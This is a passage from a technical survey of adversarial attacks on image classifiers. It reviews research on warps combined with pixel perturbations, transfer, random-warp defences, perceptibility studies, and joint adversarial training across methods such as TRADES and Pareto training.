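Here L is the loss, y is the correct label and F_a warps the image by a random amount a. The direct method, called expectation over transformation, draws several warps at each step, computes a gradient through each and averages the gradients. With 30 warps, each step takes 30 gradient evaluations instead of one.

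Xiang, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator*, approximate this average with one gradient. For shifts, they follow an earlier method by Dong and colleagues, which works as follows:

1. The gradient through a shift equals the gradient at the shifted image, moved back by the same distance.
2. Assume that the gradient at the shifted image is about the same as at the original image.
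3. The average then needs only the original gradient, moved by each possible shift and averaged according to how likely the shifts are.

The last step amounts to blurring the gradient with a fixed kernel. In the example above, averaging each weight with its neighbour gives 0.5 everywhere, so the attacker darkens every pixel. The shortcut is exact there because a linear classifier has the same gradient for every image.

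For rotation and scaling, Xiang and colleagues convert the gradient to polar coordinates, with the angle on one axis and the distance from the centre on the other. A rotation becomes a shift along the angle axis, and a small change of scale is approximately a shift along the distance axis. The attacker can then blur the gradient as before and convert it back. The method does not cover shear.

The assumption in step 2 holds only if the gradient changes slowly between images and the warped image stays close to the original in pixel values. Shifting a sharp edge by one pixel takes the image far outside a typical norm ball, so the approximation may be rough for detailed pictures and large warps.

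Xiang and colleagues report a 35.5% higher success rate than expectation over transformation, with about 99% less computation. They also report a 7.5% higher success rate than the best previous transfer attack against six defended models. Starting query attacks from their images reduced the number of queries by up to 95%.

In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability across Model Genus by Deformation-Constrained Warping* (2024), Lin, Luo and colleagues use more flexible warps to improve transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. They place control points on the image, move each by a small random amount and interpolate smoothly between them, which gives every pixel its own displacement. Because a random warp can distort the object too much, they adjust it with one gradient step that lowers the loss. They compute the gradient for the pixel perturbation through the adjusted warp and average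 it over several warps. They use this average to take a step that raises the loss, then bring the perturbation back within the norm ball.

In a combined attack, the warp and the pixel perturbation both raise the loss, whereas in the method of Lin and colleagues the warp lowers the loss and only the perturbation raises it. A warp can therefore be useful for computing a transferable perturbation without itself harming the classifier.

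Lin and colleagues tested perturbations from two convolutional models on eight vision transformers, which averaged 93.69% accuracy on unaltered images. The table gives the transformers' average accuracy after each attack, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

| Change to the image while computing the perturbation | Source Inception-v3 | Source ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts, by blurring the gradient | 70.64 | 61.60 |
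| Random resizing and padding | 61.86 | 48.23 |
| Changes of the frequency content | 48.62 | 28.84 |
| Constrained flexible warps | 33.97 | 21.99 |

The flexible warps gave the best transfer of the six methods in the full comparison, and the shortcut for shifts gave the worst. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because convolutional networks rely more on local detail than transformers do. In their preliminary tests, blurring parts of an image harmed a ResNet-50 more than a transformer. Flexible warps vary the local detail, which may push the perturbation towards features that both kinds of network use. Extra computation may also explain part of the advantage, because the flexible method needs two gradient evaluations for each of several warps at every step, while the shortcut for shifts needs one per step.

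Other attacks use the same idea. Echim and colleagues report that Byun and colleagues (2022) projected images onto three-dimensional objects while computing the perturbation, which raised the average success of attacks aimed at a chosen label by 18.7%. Sun, Su and Zheng (2024) used affine-invariant training to attack face recognition and improved both transfer and query attacks. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) extends the approach to perspective maps.

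The results of Xiang and of Lin are indirect evidence about combined attacks. Their final images contain no warp and lie inside an ordinary norm ball, so the gains come from better pixel perturbations. An attacker could use the same methods to compute the perturbation d for an image that is already warped, and d might transfer better. But the experiments do not show whether the warp itself would help or hinder transfer. No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure the transfer of images that combine an affine warp with a norm-bounded pixel perturbation.

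### Defences that warp the input at random

Because pixel perturbations are fragile, one simple defence is to rotate, rescale or shift an image by a random amount before classifying it. A perturbation fitted to the original position may then lose its effect, as in the example of the alternating weights. Xiang and colleagues show adversarial images from an earlier transfer attack that fooled a network until they were rotated, shifted or rescaled.

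In a larger study described by Echim and colleagues, Tian and colleagues (2024) applied affine warps and several kinds of blur to adversarial ImageNet photographs. The affine warps restored accuracy best in most cases. In one test, DenseNet-121 ranked the correct label among its top three answers for 90.3% of the images. But the study's attacks were PGD and two simpler gradient methods, none of which averages over warps.

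An attacker who knows about the defence can include it in the search and maximise the average loss over its random warps. With a linear classifier, for example, this works because the average score over the warps equals the score of a second linear classifier, whose weights are the original weights averaged over the warped positions. The second classifier has its own most harmful pixel perturbation. In the example with two equally likely positions, the averaged weights are all 0.5, so darkening every pixel does the most harm.

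In this example, the defence reduces the possible harm from 30 to 15 by cancelling the fine alternating pattern, but the classifier can then no longer use that pattern to recognise objects either. An attacker can still exploit any feature that affects the average score. For a deep network, the attacker averages gradients over samples of the defence's warps, and the perturbation usually has to work for most of those warps, not just on average.

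In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked a defence that randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs. By averaging gradients over these changes, they reduced its accuracy to 0% with an L_infinity budget of 0.031. The defence had looked strong mainly because earlier attacks had not fully accounted for its randomness.

Another weakness of a random warp as a defence is that it does not undo the attacker's warp in a combined attack. If the defence applies a warp B to the attacker's image T_A(x) + d, the classifier receives T_B(T_A(x)) + T_B(d). Warp B moves and blurs the pixel perturbation d, which may weaken it. But if the attacker rotates the picture by 20 degrees and the defence then rotates it by a random angle between −5 and 5 degrees, the classifier still receives a picture rotated by 15 to 25 degrees. The defence would have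 to estimate the rotation to remove it. Defences such as JPEG compression, or using fewer colour levels, remove small pixel differences but also leave the rotation in place.

Random warps can also cause errors, as Engstrom's tests with a single random warp showed. A practical defence would need much smaller warps or a classifier trained to handle warped images.

The attacker's main difficulty is computation. Averaging over 30 random warps at each PGD step would increase the full search over Engstrom's grid from 15,500 to 465,000 gradient evaluations per image. Trying only ten warps for A would reduce this to 6,000. The single-gradient approximation by Xiang and colleagues could avoid most of these evaluations if it is accurate enough for images that the attacker has already warped.

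None of the attacks described above that change both geometry and pixel values were tested against a random warp of the input at test time. GUAP's tests used undefended and adversarially trained networks, Chen and colleagues used retrained copies of one network, and Echim and colleagues used networks trained with and without their own adversarial images. How much such a warp weakens a combined attack, with or without averaging, is therefore an open question.

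## Whether combined changes remain hard to see

Attackers measure a warp in degrees or pixels of displacement, and a pixel perturbation in steps of brightness. No formula converts one unit into the other, so researchers cannot tell from the numbers alone whether a 5-degree rotation is a smaller change than a pixel perturbation of 8/255. They need a common measure, such as how often people notice each change or a score of visual similarity between the original and altered images.

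### Unnoticeable changes and label-preserving changes

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) separates two standards that papers on adversarial examples often mix. A change is unnoticeable if a person cannot tell the altered image from the original, and label-preserving if people may notice it but still give the image the same label. In the paper's notation, an unnoticeable change satisfies d*(x, x') < ε*, where d* is how different the two images look to people and the threshold ε* may vary from image to image.

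A 30-degree rotation, the angle between neighbouring hours on a clock face, is plainly noticeable next to the original. Engstrom and colleagues chose that limit to keep images visually similar, but they did not test it on people. At most, the rotation preserves the correct label, which it does when the task is to recognise a truck but not when it is to tell which way an arrow points. Zhang and Wang's flow warps of at most 0.3 pixel, by contrast, may well be unnoticeable.

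The relevant standard depends on who will look at the image. Someone who never sees the original cannot know that the photograph was once level, so a visible tilt may not raise suspicion.

Laidlaw and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to judge how perceptible seven types of attack were, each at several budgets. The types included L_infinity, L_2, spatial and colour changes. An evaluator can use such data to choose a warp budget and a pixel budget that produce changes people notice equally often.

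### What people saw in flow-warped images

In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) ran a human study of flow warps without pixel perturbation. They made 600 adversarial images from ImageNet-like photographs. In each trial, participants saw an original and its warped version side by side for two seconds, then had unlimited time to say which looked more realistic. The 93 participants made 2,740 judgements, at most 50 each.

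Participants chose the warped image in 47.01% of trials (±1.96 points), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Spotting the original in about 6% of trials and guessing in the rest would give the same result. The warps were therefore very hard to see, but probably not invisible.

Three features of the study limit what it shows about combined attacks. Participants judged realism, and a change can be obvious yet realistic, as when a photograph is slightly tilted. The warps were also very small, because Xiao and colleagues looked for the least deformation that would fool an undefended network. They report a typical displacement of 0.000211 without stating the unit. Even if this is a fraction of the image's width, it is only about 0.06 pixel in a photograph 299 pixels wide. Fooling a norm-trained model may take a larger warp, which people might notice. Finally, the study compared warped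 images only with originals and included no pixel perturbations, although Zhang and colleagues cite it in their paper on the universal attack GUAP as proof that people find warps harder to notice than pixel perturbations.

### Why two unnoticeable changes may be noticeable together

Jordan and colleagues reason that if people overlook a little noise and a small warp separately, they will probably overlook both at once. This is plausible but does not follow, because two changes that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. For example, two shades of grey can each look identical to a shade between them but different from each other.

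The same problem arises with the distance d*. Suppose it obeys the triangle inequality, so that going from x to x' by way of another image is never shorter than going directly. Then

d*(x, T_A(x) + d) ≤ d*(x, T_A(x)) + d*(T_A(x), T_A(x) + d)

If the visible differences from the warp and the pixel perturbation are each just below the threshold ε*, the combined difference can come close to 2ε*. A split-budget attack is safer. If the visible difference grows in proportion to the budget, a share β of one change and a share 1 − β of the other add up to at most ε*. With full budgets, only a test on people can show whether the combined change is hard to see, because the noise might hide the traces of the warp or draw attention to them.

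Xiao's participants saw warps alone, and Laidlaw and colleagues name each attack type separately. It is therefore an open question whether people notice an affine warp and a pixel perturbation in the same image.

### Automatic measures of visual similarity

Jordan and colleagues replaced human judges with two automatic measures, SSIM and LPIPS. SSIM compares statistics of small regions in two images and equals 1 when the images are identical, so 1 − SSIM serves as a distance. LPIPS runs both images through a neural network trained on photographs, rescales the network's internal values at each layer to a standard length, and measures how much they differ between the images. In the human study by Laidlaw and colleagues, LPIPS agreed well with people's judgements across all the attack types.

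Jordan's experiment used a small CIFAR-10 network trained on noise combined with flow warps. The attacks added the noise, then warped the image. The table shows LPIPS multiplied by 1,000 and (1 − SSIM) multiplied by 100.

| Noise budget | Flow budget (pixels) | Accuracy (%) | LPIPS | 1 − SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0 | 36.09 | 2.83 | 1.79 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 24.30 | 5.00 | 3.63 |
| 8/255 | 0.4 | 22.81 | 2.63 | 1.56 |
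| 4/255 | 0.8 | 28.20 | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 2/255 | 1.6 | 22.03 | 3.45 | 2.57 |
| 8/255 | 1.6 | 9.74 | 4.13 | 2.75 |

Allowing a flow of 0.4 pixel on top of the full noise budget lowered accuracy by 13 points and left the images slightly closer to the originals on both measures. This can happen because the search does not have to use its whole budget, and less noise is probably enough where a small warp helps to fool the network. Using half of each budget also lowered accuracy more than the full noise budget alone, and the images were closer to the originals on both measures.

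The full-budget attack was by far the most harmful, but its LPIPS distance was 46% larger than that of noise alone. Jordan's claim that combined attacks do more harm without looking worse therefore holds for some choices of budget, but not when an attack uses both budgets in full and is compared with noise alone.

Jordan and colleagues also compared attacks at equal success rates. They removed the budgets and searched for the image with the smallest LPIPS distance from the original that still fooled a norm-trained network. Both versions of the search succeeded on every image they tried.

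| What the search could change | LPIPS | 1 − SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.231 | 0.0383 |
| Noise and flow warp | 0.158 | 0.0245 |

Adding the warp cut the distance by 32% on LPIPS and 36% on SSIM. However, noise of unlimited size can turn any image into any other, so the noise-only search could also have reached every image in the second row. An exhaustive search would have found images at least as close using noise alone. The warp must therefore have helped by making such images easier to find, which is useful to an attacker.

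Both experiments depend on how well the measures match human sight. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested this with 12,227 sets of three images, each containing a reference and two distorted versions. In every set, all the people asked had picked the same version as closer to the reference. Ghildyal and Liu then altered that version until the measure scored the other as closer. Every measure they tested, including LPIPS, was vulnerable to changes they describe as imperceptible. They also found that combining flow warps with PGD made images crafted against LPIPS more effective against other measures.

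These attacks make a measured difference large when people see almost none. Jordan's search would go wrong in the opposite case, if the LPIPS distance were small but people saw a large difference. The study is therefore more a reason for caution about LPIPS than direct evidence against Jordan's result. Some evidence also favours LPIPS. Laidlaw and colleagues built an attack that limits LPIPS directly instead of limiting warps and noise separately, and found it by far the strongest at a given level of perceptibility.

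### Why L_2 distance is a poor judge of warps

Zhang and colleagues used the L_2 norm to argue that GUAP's images look closer to the originals when a warp replaces some of the noise. In attacks on GoogLeNet, once the noise budget exceeded 0.02, a warp with less noise gave a smaller average L_2 distance than more noise alone.

Combining a warp with noise can give a smaller L_2 distance than noise alone, largely because the combination uses less noise. If the noise uses its full budget at every pixel, lowering the budget from 0.04 to 0.03 shrinks its L_2 norm by a quarter. If the warp's pixel changes are uncorrelated with the noise, the squared L_2 norms add. The warp can then change pixel values by a root-mean-square amount of √(0.04² − 0.03²), or about 0.026, before the total distance matches that of the original noise. If the noise budget stayed at 0.04, adding the same warp would increase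 the distance.

L_2 distance can rank warps and noise in the wrong order of visibility. In the earlier example, moving a white stroke by one pixel gives an L_2 distance of about 6.3, although the digit looks the same. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.23 gives about the same distance but covers the picture in visible grain. Zhang and colleagues make a similar objection to pixel norms in their introduction, where they show a warped photograph that looks almost unchanged but has a large L_infinity distance.

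In the GUAP paper's examples, how visible the warp was depended on the content of the picture. At higher warp budgets, some photographs still looked unaltered, while in others straight lines had become visibly curved. The researchers set τ, GUAP's limit on how unevenly the warp moves the picture, to 0.1 because they judged by eye that the distortion in the second group became perceptible above that value.

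### Black borders and lost content

Black corners can make even a tiny rotation noticeable. A 30-degree rotation about the centre leaves about 15% of a square frame black. A one-degree rotation leaves less than 1% black, but in an image 224 pixels wide it still produces four black wedges, each about 111 pixels long and up to 2 pixels thick.

An attacker can enlarge a rotated picture to fill the corners left empty by the rotation, but this crops its edges. A one-degree rotation requires enlarging the picture by 1.7%, which removes about 3% of its area. A 30-degree rotation requires enlarging it by 37%, which removes almost half.

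Software can also use the black border that a warp leaves. Tramèr and Boneh describe a defence for CIFAR-10 that sends images with black border pixels to a model trained on rotations and shifts, and all others to a model trained on norm-bounded pixel perturbations. This works when an attacker uses only a warp or only a pixel perturbation. A combined attack defeats it because the image goes to the warp-trained model, which had 0.0% accuracy under their pixel attack.

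The next table shows the accuracy (%) of standard models under Engstrom and colleagues' grid search, without pixel perturbations. It compares ordinary frames with the larger black canvas they used to keep the whole image in view.

| Dataset and frame | Unaltered images | Shifts only | Rotations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62 | 66.17 | 24.71 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10, black canvas | 91.81 | 83.38 | 12.44 | 6.55 |
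| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.96 | 60.42 | 44.98 | 31.42 |
| ImageNet, black canvas | 73.60 | 28.03 | 23.81 | 15.38 |

Lost content may explain part of the damage from shifts on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 17 points higher with the canvas. But it cannot explain the failures as a whole, because rotations did more harm with the canvas on both datasets, and so did shifts on ImageNet.

The canvas test leaves open whether the networks reacted to the tilted edge of the picture against the black, which they had not seen in training. Engstrom and colleagues also ran the attack with no black, filling the gaps with a mirror image of the picture. The standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was 5.37% with mirror filling and 8.08% with black filling in the same test. This difference may mean little, because their main results give 2.80% for black filling and they do not explain the discrepancy. The model failed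 on more than nine images in ten with either filling, so the attack works without black corners.

The type of filling mattered more for models trained on random warps. One model trained with black filling had 59.87% accuracy against warps with black filling and 40.55% against warps with mirrored filling. A model trained on both had 56.95% and 52.60% accuracy, respectively. A tester who uses only the filling from training may therefore overestimate robustness.

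### Blur from interpolation

The averaging in bilinear interpolation leaves a subtler trace by fading fine detail. Shifting alternating light and dark stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by 0.3 pixel leaves 40% of their contrast, and shifting them by half a pixel turns them into an even grey. Broader detail fades much less. A smooth pattern repeating every eight pixels keeps at least 92% of its contrast under any such shift.

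A warp can be too small to notice as movement and still soften the texture of a picture. A shift by a whole number of pixels causes no blur. In a rotation, the fractional part of the shift varies across the image, so some patches stay sharp while others soften. How visible this is to people will depend on the size at which they view the image and how much fine detail it contains.

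## Training against warps and pixel perturbations together

Adversarial training protects a network mainly against the kinds of change included in its training. To protect against both warps and pixel perturbations, a developer can train on both warped images and perturbed images, on whichever of the two has the higher loss, or on images that combine a warp with a pixel perturbation. The trials that include warps date from 2017 to 2022, and most used convolutional networks and small images.

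### Training on the worst of ten warps

Training on pixel perturbations minimises the average, over the training images, of the highest loss that a permitted perturbation can cause. Engstrom and colleagues applied the same idea to warps, so the loss for each image becomes

max over A of L(T_A(x), y)

where L is the loss, y is the correct label and T_A(x) is the warped image. A full grid search at every training step would multiply the training time by nearly the number of warps in the grid. They instead drew ten random warps for each image and trained on the one with the highest loss. This takes ten forward passes and one backward pass through the network, while ordinary training takes one of each, so it needs roughly six times as much computation.

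The table gives accuracy in percent on unaltered images and under the grid search over rotations and shifts. No attack in the table includes a pixel perturbation.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.62 | 2.80 | 75.96 | 31.42 |
| One random warp per image | 90.02 | 58.90 | 65.96 | 32.90 |
| Worst of ten warps | 91.34 | 69.17 | 76.14 | 52.76 |

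On ImageNet, training on random warps lowered accuracy on unaltered images by ten points and gave almost no protection. Training on the worst of ten random warps raised accuracy under the grid search by 21 points without lowering accuracy on unaltered images. On MNIST, training on random warps already gave 95.79% accuracy under the grid search, and training on the worst of ten gave 97.32%.

Engstrom and colleagues also had the network classify several copies of an image, each with a small random rotation and shift, and return the most common label. With this voting and a slightly wider range of training warps, accuracy under the grid search rose to 81.52% on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model reached about 56%.

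### Training on the worse attack or on both attacks

Warp training alone gives no protection against pixel perturbations. Tramèr and Boneh found that their warp-trained models had 0.0% accuracy under a pixel attack, so they compared two ways of training on both attacks. The "average" method trains on a warped copy and a perturbed copy of every image. The "max" method trains only on the copy with the higher loss.

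The next table compares these objectives with the others in this section. It lists compute as the number of forward and backward passes per image, assuming ten random warps and k steps of PGD. Ordinary training takes two passes.

| Training | Loss for each image | Passes | Passes if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warps only | max_A L(T_A(x)) | 11 | 11 |
| Pixel perturbations only | max_d L(x + d) | 2k + 2 | 22 |
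| Average | ½ max_A L(T_A(x)) + ½ max_d L(x + d) | 2k + 13 | 33 |
| Max | the larger of max_A L(T_A(x)) and max_d L(x + d) | 2k + 12 | 32 |
| Combined, worst warp first | max_A,d L(T_A(x) + d) | 2k + 12 | 32 |

Training on combined images therefore takes no more compute than training on the worse of the two attacks, as long as the developer picks the warp first and runs PGD only once. Running PGD from all ten warps would take about 200 passes.

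Tramèr and Boneh tested their models on 1,000 images with rotations of up to 30 degrees, shifts of up to 3 pixels, and pixel budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10. Under the union attack, the "max" models had 83.8% accuracy on MNIST and 65.7% on CIFAR-10. The "average" models had 82.9% and 65.2%, and these differences are too small to show that either method is better.

On MNIST, separate models trained for each attack reached 91.4% under the pixel attack and 94.6% under the warp attack. A single model that lost nothing by training on both attacks could at best match the lower figure, and the "max" model fell 7.6 points short of it. On CIFAR-10 the shortfall was 5.3 points. The two kinds of robustness therefore conflict, but far less than they do on artificial data, where Theorem 2 proves that they are nearly mutually exclusive.

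Part of the shortfall on CIFAR-10 may come from too little training data. Both models reached 100% accuracy on the training data, which suggests that they memorised images instead of finding features that resist both attacks. The "average" model also failed to find an easy solution. It averaged 73.0% over the two attacks, while the defence described earlier, which uses black borders to choose between two specialised networks, would average about 77%.

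Tramèr and Boneh then ran the split-budget attack on the "max" models. For a share β, the attack draws random rotations of up to 30β degrees and shifts of up to 3β pixels. It then runs a pixel attack with the remaining budget, (1 − β)ε, from each warped image and keeps the worst result. For comparison, they split the budget between two pixel norms, L_infinity and L_1 (the sum of the absolute changes), on a model trained against both. That attack alternates between updating the two perturbations.

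| Dataset and attacks | Accuracy, union (%) | Accuracy, split budget (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L_infinity and warp | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L_infinity and warp | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L_infinity and L_1 | 61.1 | 58.0 |

Mixing a warp with a pixel perturbation lowered accuracy by 21.2 and 9.7 points, and mixing two pixel norms lowered it by 3.1. This agrees with Theorem 4 and Claim 3, which predict that mixing in a warp helps the attacker and that mixing two norms on a linear classifier does not. A weak union attack is unlikely to explain the larger drops, since the union attack used the full grid of warps and 100-step pixel attacks with 20 to 40 restarts. Training on the worse of two attacks therefore leaves a model vulnerable to mixtures of the two that stay within the split budgets.

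### Training on the combined attack

Zhang and Wang trained on images with both changes, using flow warps of up to 0.3 pixels and pixel perturbations of up to 8/255. They ran their double-pass algorithm for five rounds on each training image, which takes ten gradient evaluations, compared with seven for the pixel-trained baseline. The CIFAR-10 results are in percent, and every attack took 20 steps.

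| Trained on | Unaltered | Pixel attack | Flow warp | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel perturbations | 85.7 | 44.9 | 45.6 | 11.6 |
| Flow warps | 91.0 | 18.7 | 70.8 | 13.4 |
| Both combined | 76.4 | 50.4 | 60.2 | 29.6 |

Joint training raised accuracy under the combined attack by 18 points and lowered it on unaltered images by 9.3. It also improved accuracy under the pixel attack alone, which Zhang and Wang take as a sign that the two kinds of training help each other. But the models trained with warps also had 300 passes over the data instead of 100. Joint training also aimed its attacks at a random wrong label and used softened labels, which give the wrong classes a small share of the probability. The flow-trained model had the same number of passes as the jointly trained one, so comparing those two gives better evidence that the combined images themselves help.

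Zhang and Wang obtained much higher figures with a one-step version. Like Bilateral, the earlier method for pixel attacks, it takes a single step per training image towards a wrong label and trains with softened labels. Zhang and Wang compared the double pass with the cascade of two separate attacks and the single pass mentioned earlier.

| One-step training | Unaltered | Single-step pixel attack | 20-step pixel attack | Flow warp | Combined attack |
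|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 92.3 | 92.2 | 48.7 | 49.4 | 31.8 |
| Single pass | 91.8 | 95.5 | 32.6 | 44.9 | 23.8 |
| Double pass | 92.1 | 88.7 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 53.1 |

On these figures, the double pass is clearly better than the other two. It outperforms the five-step version on every attack and keeps 92.1% accuracy on unaltered images. This result is suspicious because the double pass needs less compute yet does better on every measure, and figures in the same paper give good reasons to doubt it.

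### Why the one-step result is too high

The one-step model's true robust accuracy is below 53.1%. A 100-step pixel attack alone lowers the upper bound to 52.7%, and applying the warp and the pixel perturbation in reverse order probably lowers it to 48.5%.

The model's true accuracy under the combined attack could be much lower. Going from 20 to 100 steps lowered its accuracy under the pixel attack by 11.3 points, and Zhang and Wang report no 100-step combined attack. The same drop under the combined attack would leave accuracy at about 42%, and a stronger attack than PGD might lower it further.

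A likely cause is gradient masking, in which the gradient near an image points in unhelpful directions, so the attack fails to find nearby images that would fool the model. The single-pass model was more accurate after a single-step attack (95.5%) than on unaltered images (91.8%), probably because it had learned to use the pattern that such an attack leaves behind. On the double-pass model, one step of the pixel attack lowered accuracy by 3.4 points and 20 steps lowered it by 28. On the model trained with five steps, one step already lowered accuracy by 20.6 points and 20 steps lowered it by 26, as one would expect if the gradient is useful.

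The results for models trained on smaller budgets look even less plausible. With training budgets of 2/255 and 0.1 pixel, accuracy was 67.5% under a 100-step pixel attack of 8/255 and 61.5% under the combined attack. The best CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench*, the comparison from 2026, had 64% accuracy at the same pixel budget. That figure is not strictly comparable because it comes from AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD, but it would still be surprising if a network from 2019, trained on a quarter of the pixel budget, had really been that robust.

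Zhang and Wang offer a black-box test as evidence that the robustness is real. They attacked the one-step model with adversarial images made on two other networks.

| Source of the attack | Single-step pixel | 20-step pixel | Flow warp | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 88.7 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 53.1 |
| Undefended network | 88.7 | 90.7 | 90.4 | 90.5 |
| Second copy, trained the same way | 88.7 | 82.4 | 85.2 | 79.8 |

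Transferred images did less harm than images made on the model itself. If they had done more, that would have been strong evidence of masking. But both sources of transferred images were poor choices. Images from undefended networks usually do little harm to adversarially trained ones, and the second copy may have the same misleading gradients as the first. A network trained with many-step PGD would have been a better source.

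The first column is odd because the single-step attack left exactly 88.7% accuracy whichever network supplied the gradient. Unless this is a copying error, the model's own gradient helped a single-step attacker no more than the gradient of an unrelated, undefended network.

The CIFAR-100 and SVHN results also come from the one-step version, which had 26.6% and 38.8% accuracy under the combined attack, compared with 14.5% and 35.0% for Bilateral. The same doubt applies to all four figures, especially to the small gain on SVHN.

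Training with more attack steps does not rule out gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network on three pixel norms with full multi-step attacks, and it seemed robust to all three. When they tried gradient-free attacks, the network classified only about half the images correctly. So although the 29.6% from Zhang and Wang's five-step training is more credible than the 53.1%, it is still an upper limit from a 20-step search.

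### Union, combined and alternating training compared

Rowe and colleagues compared several training methods at full budgets, with the same network design, settings and random seed. They used TRADES, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on the unaltered image:

L(f(x), y) + λ · max over x' in S of D(f(x), f(x'))

Here f(x) is the network's output, D measures how much the outputs for two images differ, S is the set of images that the attacker may use, and λ sets the weight of robustness. The models differ only in S. To find a combined image during training, they took the worst of ten random warps and then ran PGD from it. For another model, TRADES-All, they randomly chose a pixel perturbation, a warp or a combination of both for each training image.

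For the tests, they searched a grid of 300 rotations and shifts, kept the worst warp, and ran Adaptive AutoAttack, a strong white-box pixel attack, starting from that warped image. The limits were 30 degrees for rotation, 3 pixels for shifts, and 0.031 (about 8/255) for the pixel perturbation. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with λ = 6, and training time in hours on one GPU.

| Trained on | Unaltered | Pixel | Warp | Union | Combined | Hours |
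|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel perturbations | 84.92 | 53.01 | 18.51 | 10.55 | 3.52 | 35.4 |
| Warps | 94.91 | 0.00 | 81.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 21.2 |
| Worse of the two | 84.72 | 50.66 | 77.39 | 49.86 | 14.25 | 49.6 |
| Combined images | 82.77 | 39.84 | 68.01 | 38.62 | 19.40 | 47.5 |
| All three at random | 83.65 | 49.45 | 76.01 | 49.17 | 35.33 | 30.4 |

The model trained on the worse of the two attacks looks robust under the union attack, with almost 50% accuracy, but loses 36 points when the attacker can use both the warp and the pixel perturbation at full strength. Tramèr and Boneh's split-budget attack, which had a smaller pixel budget, lowered their CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by about 10 points.

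Training only on combined images did little better, with 19.40% accuracy under the combined attack, and it was clearly worse than training on the worse attack in every other test. Choosing at random among the three kinds of image gave 35.33% under the combined attack and lost about one point in the other tests. It also took less compute than either of the other methods, because only two thirds of the training images need a PGD search and only two thirds need a search over warps.

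Rowe and colleagues link this success to stability. They measured how far the network's output moved between an original image and its attacked version, for warps of different sizes. Of the robust models, TRADES-All had the most stable outputs under combined changes. This doesn't explain much, since a model that resists an attack will usually have outputs that move little. Another possibility is that images with both changes at full strength are too hard to learn from on their own, and that the easier images help the model learn.

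Only part of the ranking held across all the values of λ tested, two on CIFAR-10 and three on MNIST. The model trained on the worse attack always did worse under the combined attack than the model trained on combined images. Random alternation beat combined images at both values on CIFAR-10, but the order varied on MNIST. There, random alternation had 49.47% to combined images' 55.61% with λ = 1, and 61.74% to 58.21% with λ = 6. Each result comes from a single training run.

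All the accuracies under the combined attack are upper limits, because the pixel attack started only from the warp that was most harmful on its own, and one of the other 299 may be a more harmful starting point. The test also used the same search order as the training, so a model trained on combined images may have learned to resist this search. The scores depend on the choice of pixel attack too, and TRADES-All would have scored 40.24% with 20 steps of PGD in place of Adaptive AutoAttack. Running the pixel attack from many warps would be a fairer test of the 35.33%.

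### How far one kind of robustness costs the other

Kamath and colleagues trained models on progressively larger pixel perturbations and found that robustness to warps steadily fell. To reduce this trade-off, they propose a curriculum that starts with easy warps and pixel perturbations and gradually makes both harder. They report that it improves both kinds of robustness at once.

Sun and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how training weighs the attacks. The "max" method trains on whichever attack has the highest loss, so if the pixel attack is much stronger than the warp, the network trains almost entirely on the pixel attack. In their experiments, the "max" model became increasingly like an ordinary norm-trained model as they raised the pixel budget. The "average" method has a related weakness because it gives the attacks equal weight even when one is much stronger.

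Their alternative, Pareto adversarial training, recalculates the weights throughout training. It has four losses, L0 to L3, for unaltered images, pixel perturbations, flow warps and affine warps. At each step it chooses non-negative weights a0 to a3, adding up to 1, that minimise the average of

(a_i · L_i − a_j · L_j)², summed over all pairs i and j

subject to a1·L1 + a2·L2 + a3·L3 = r. The squared differences keep any one weighted loss from dominating. The developer sets r, and a larger r shifts weight from accuracy on unaltered images to robustness. "Pareto" refers to the aim, which is a model that cannot improve on one loss without getting worse on another.

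The table gives results on CIFAR-10. Each score is the average accuracy, in percent, over several strengths of one attack.

| Training | Pixel score | Flow score | Affine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.82 | 9.34 | 57.28 |
| Pixel perturbations | 70.24 | 72.29 | 18.94 |
| Max | 52.04 | 85.31 | 40.06 |
| Average | 49.68 | 79.88 | 64.98 |
| Pareto, r = 4.0 | 51.65 | 80.38 | 66.36 |

Norm training lowered the affine score by 38 points but raised the flow score by 63, so it made results worse only on affine warps. Training on several attacks recovered the affine score, except with the "max" method. Pareto training beat the average by at most two points on each score, a difference that could be due to chance.

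The difference was larger when Sun and colleagues doubled the training budget for pixel perturbations to 16/255. The "average" model then had an accuracy of 56.39% on unaltered images and an affine score of 51.36%. Pareto training with r = 4.0 raised these to 71.68% and 59.69%, and its pixel and flow scores were less than two points lower. Adjusting the weights therefore seems worthwhile mainly when one attack is much stronger than the others.

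The affine scores probably overstate robustness. The standard network scored 57.28%, while Engstrom and colleagues' grid search reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network to 2.80% accuracy. Some of this gap may come from the different attack budgets and the weak attacks included in the first score, but Sun and colleagues also searched for affine warps by gradient, which failed in Engstrom's comparison. A grid search could change the ranking. Sun and colleagues also never combined a warp and a pixel perturbation in the same image, so their scores cannot be used to tell which method best resists a combined attack.

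### Training on other combinations

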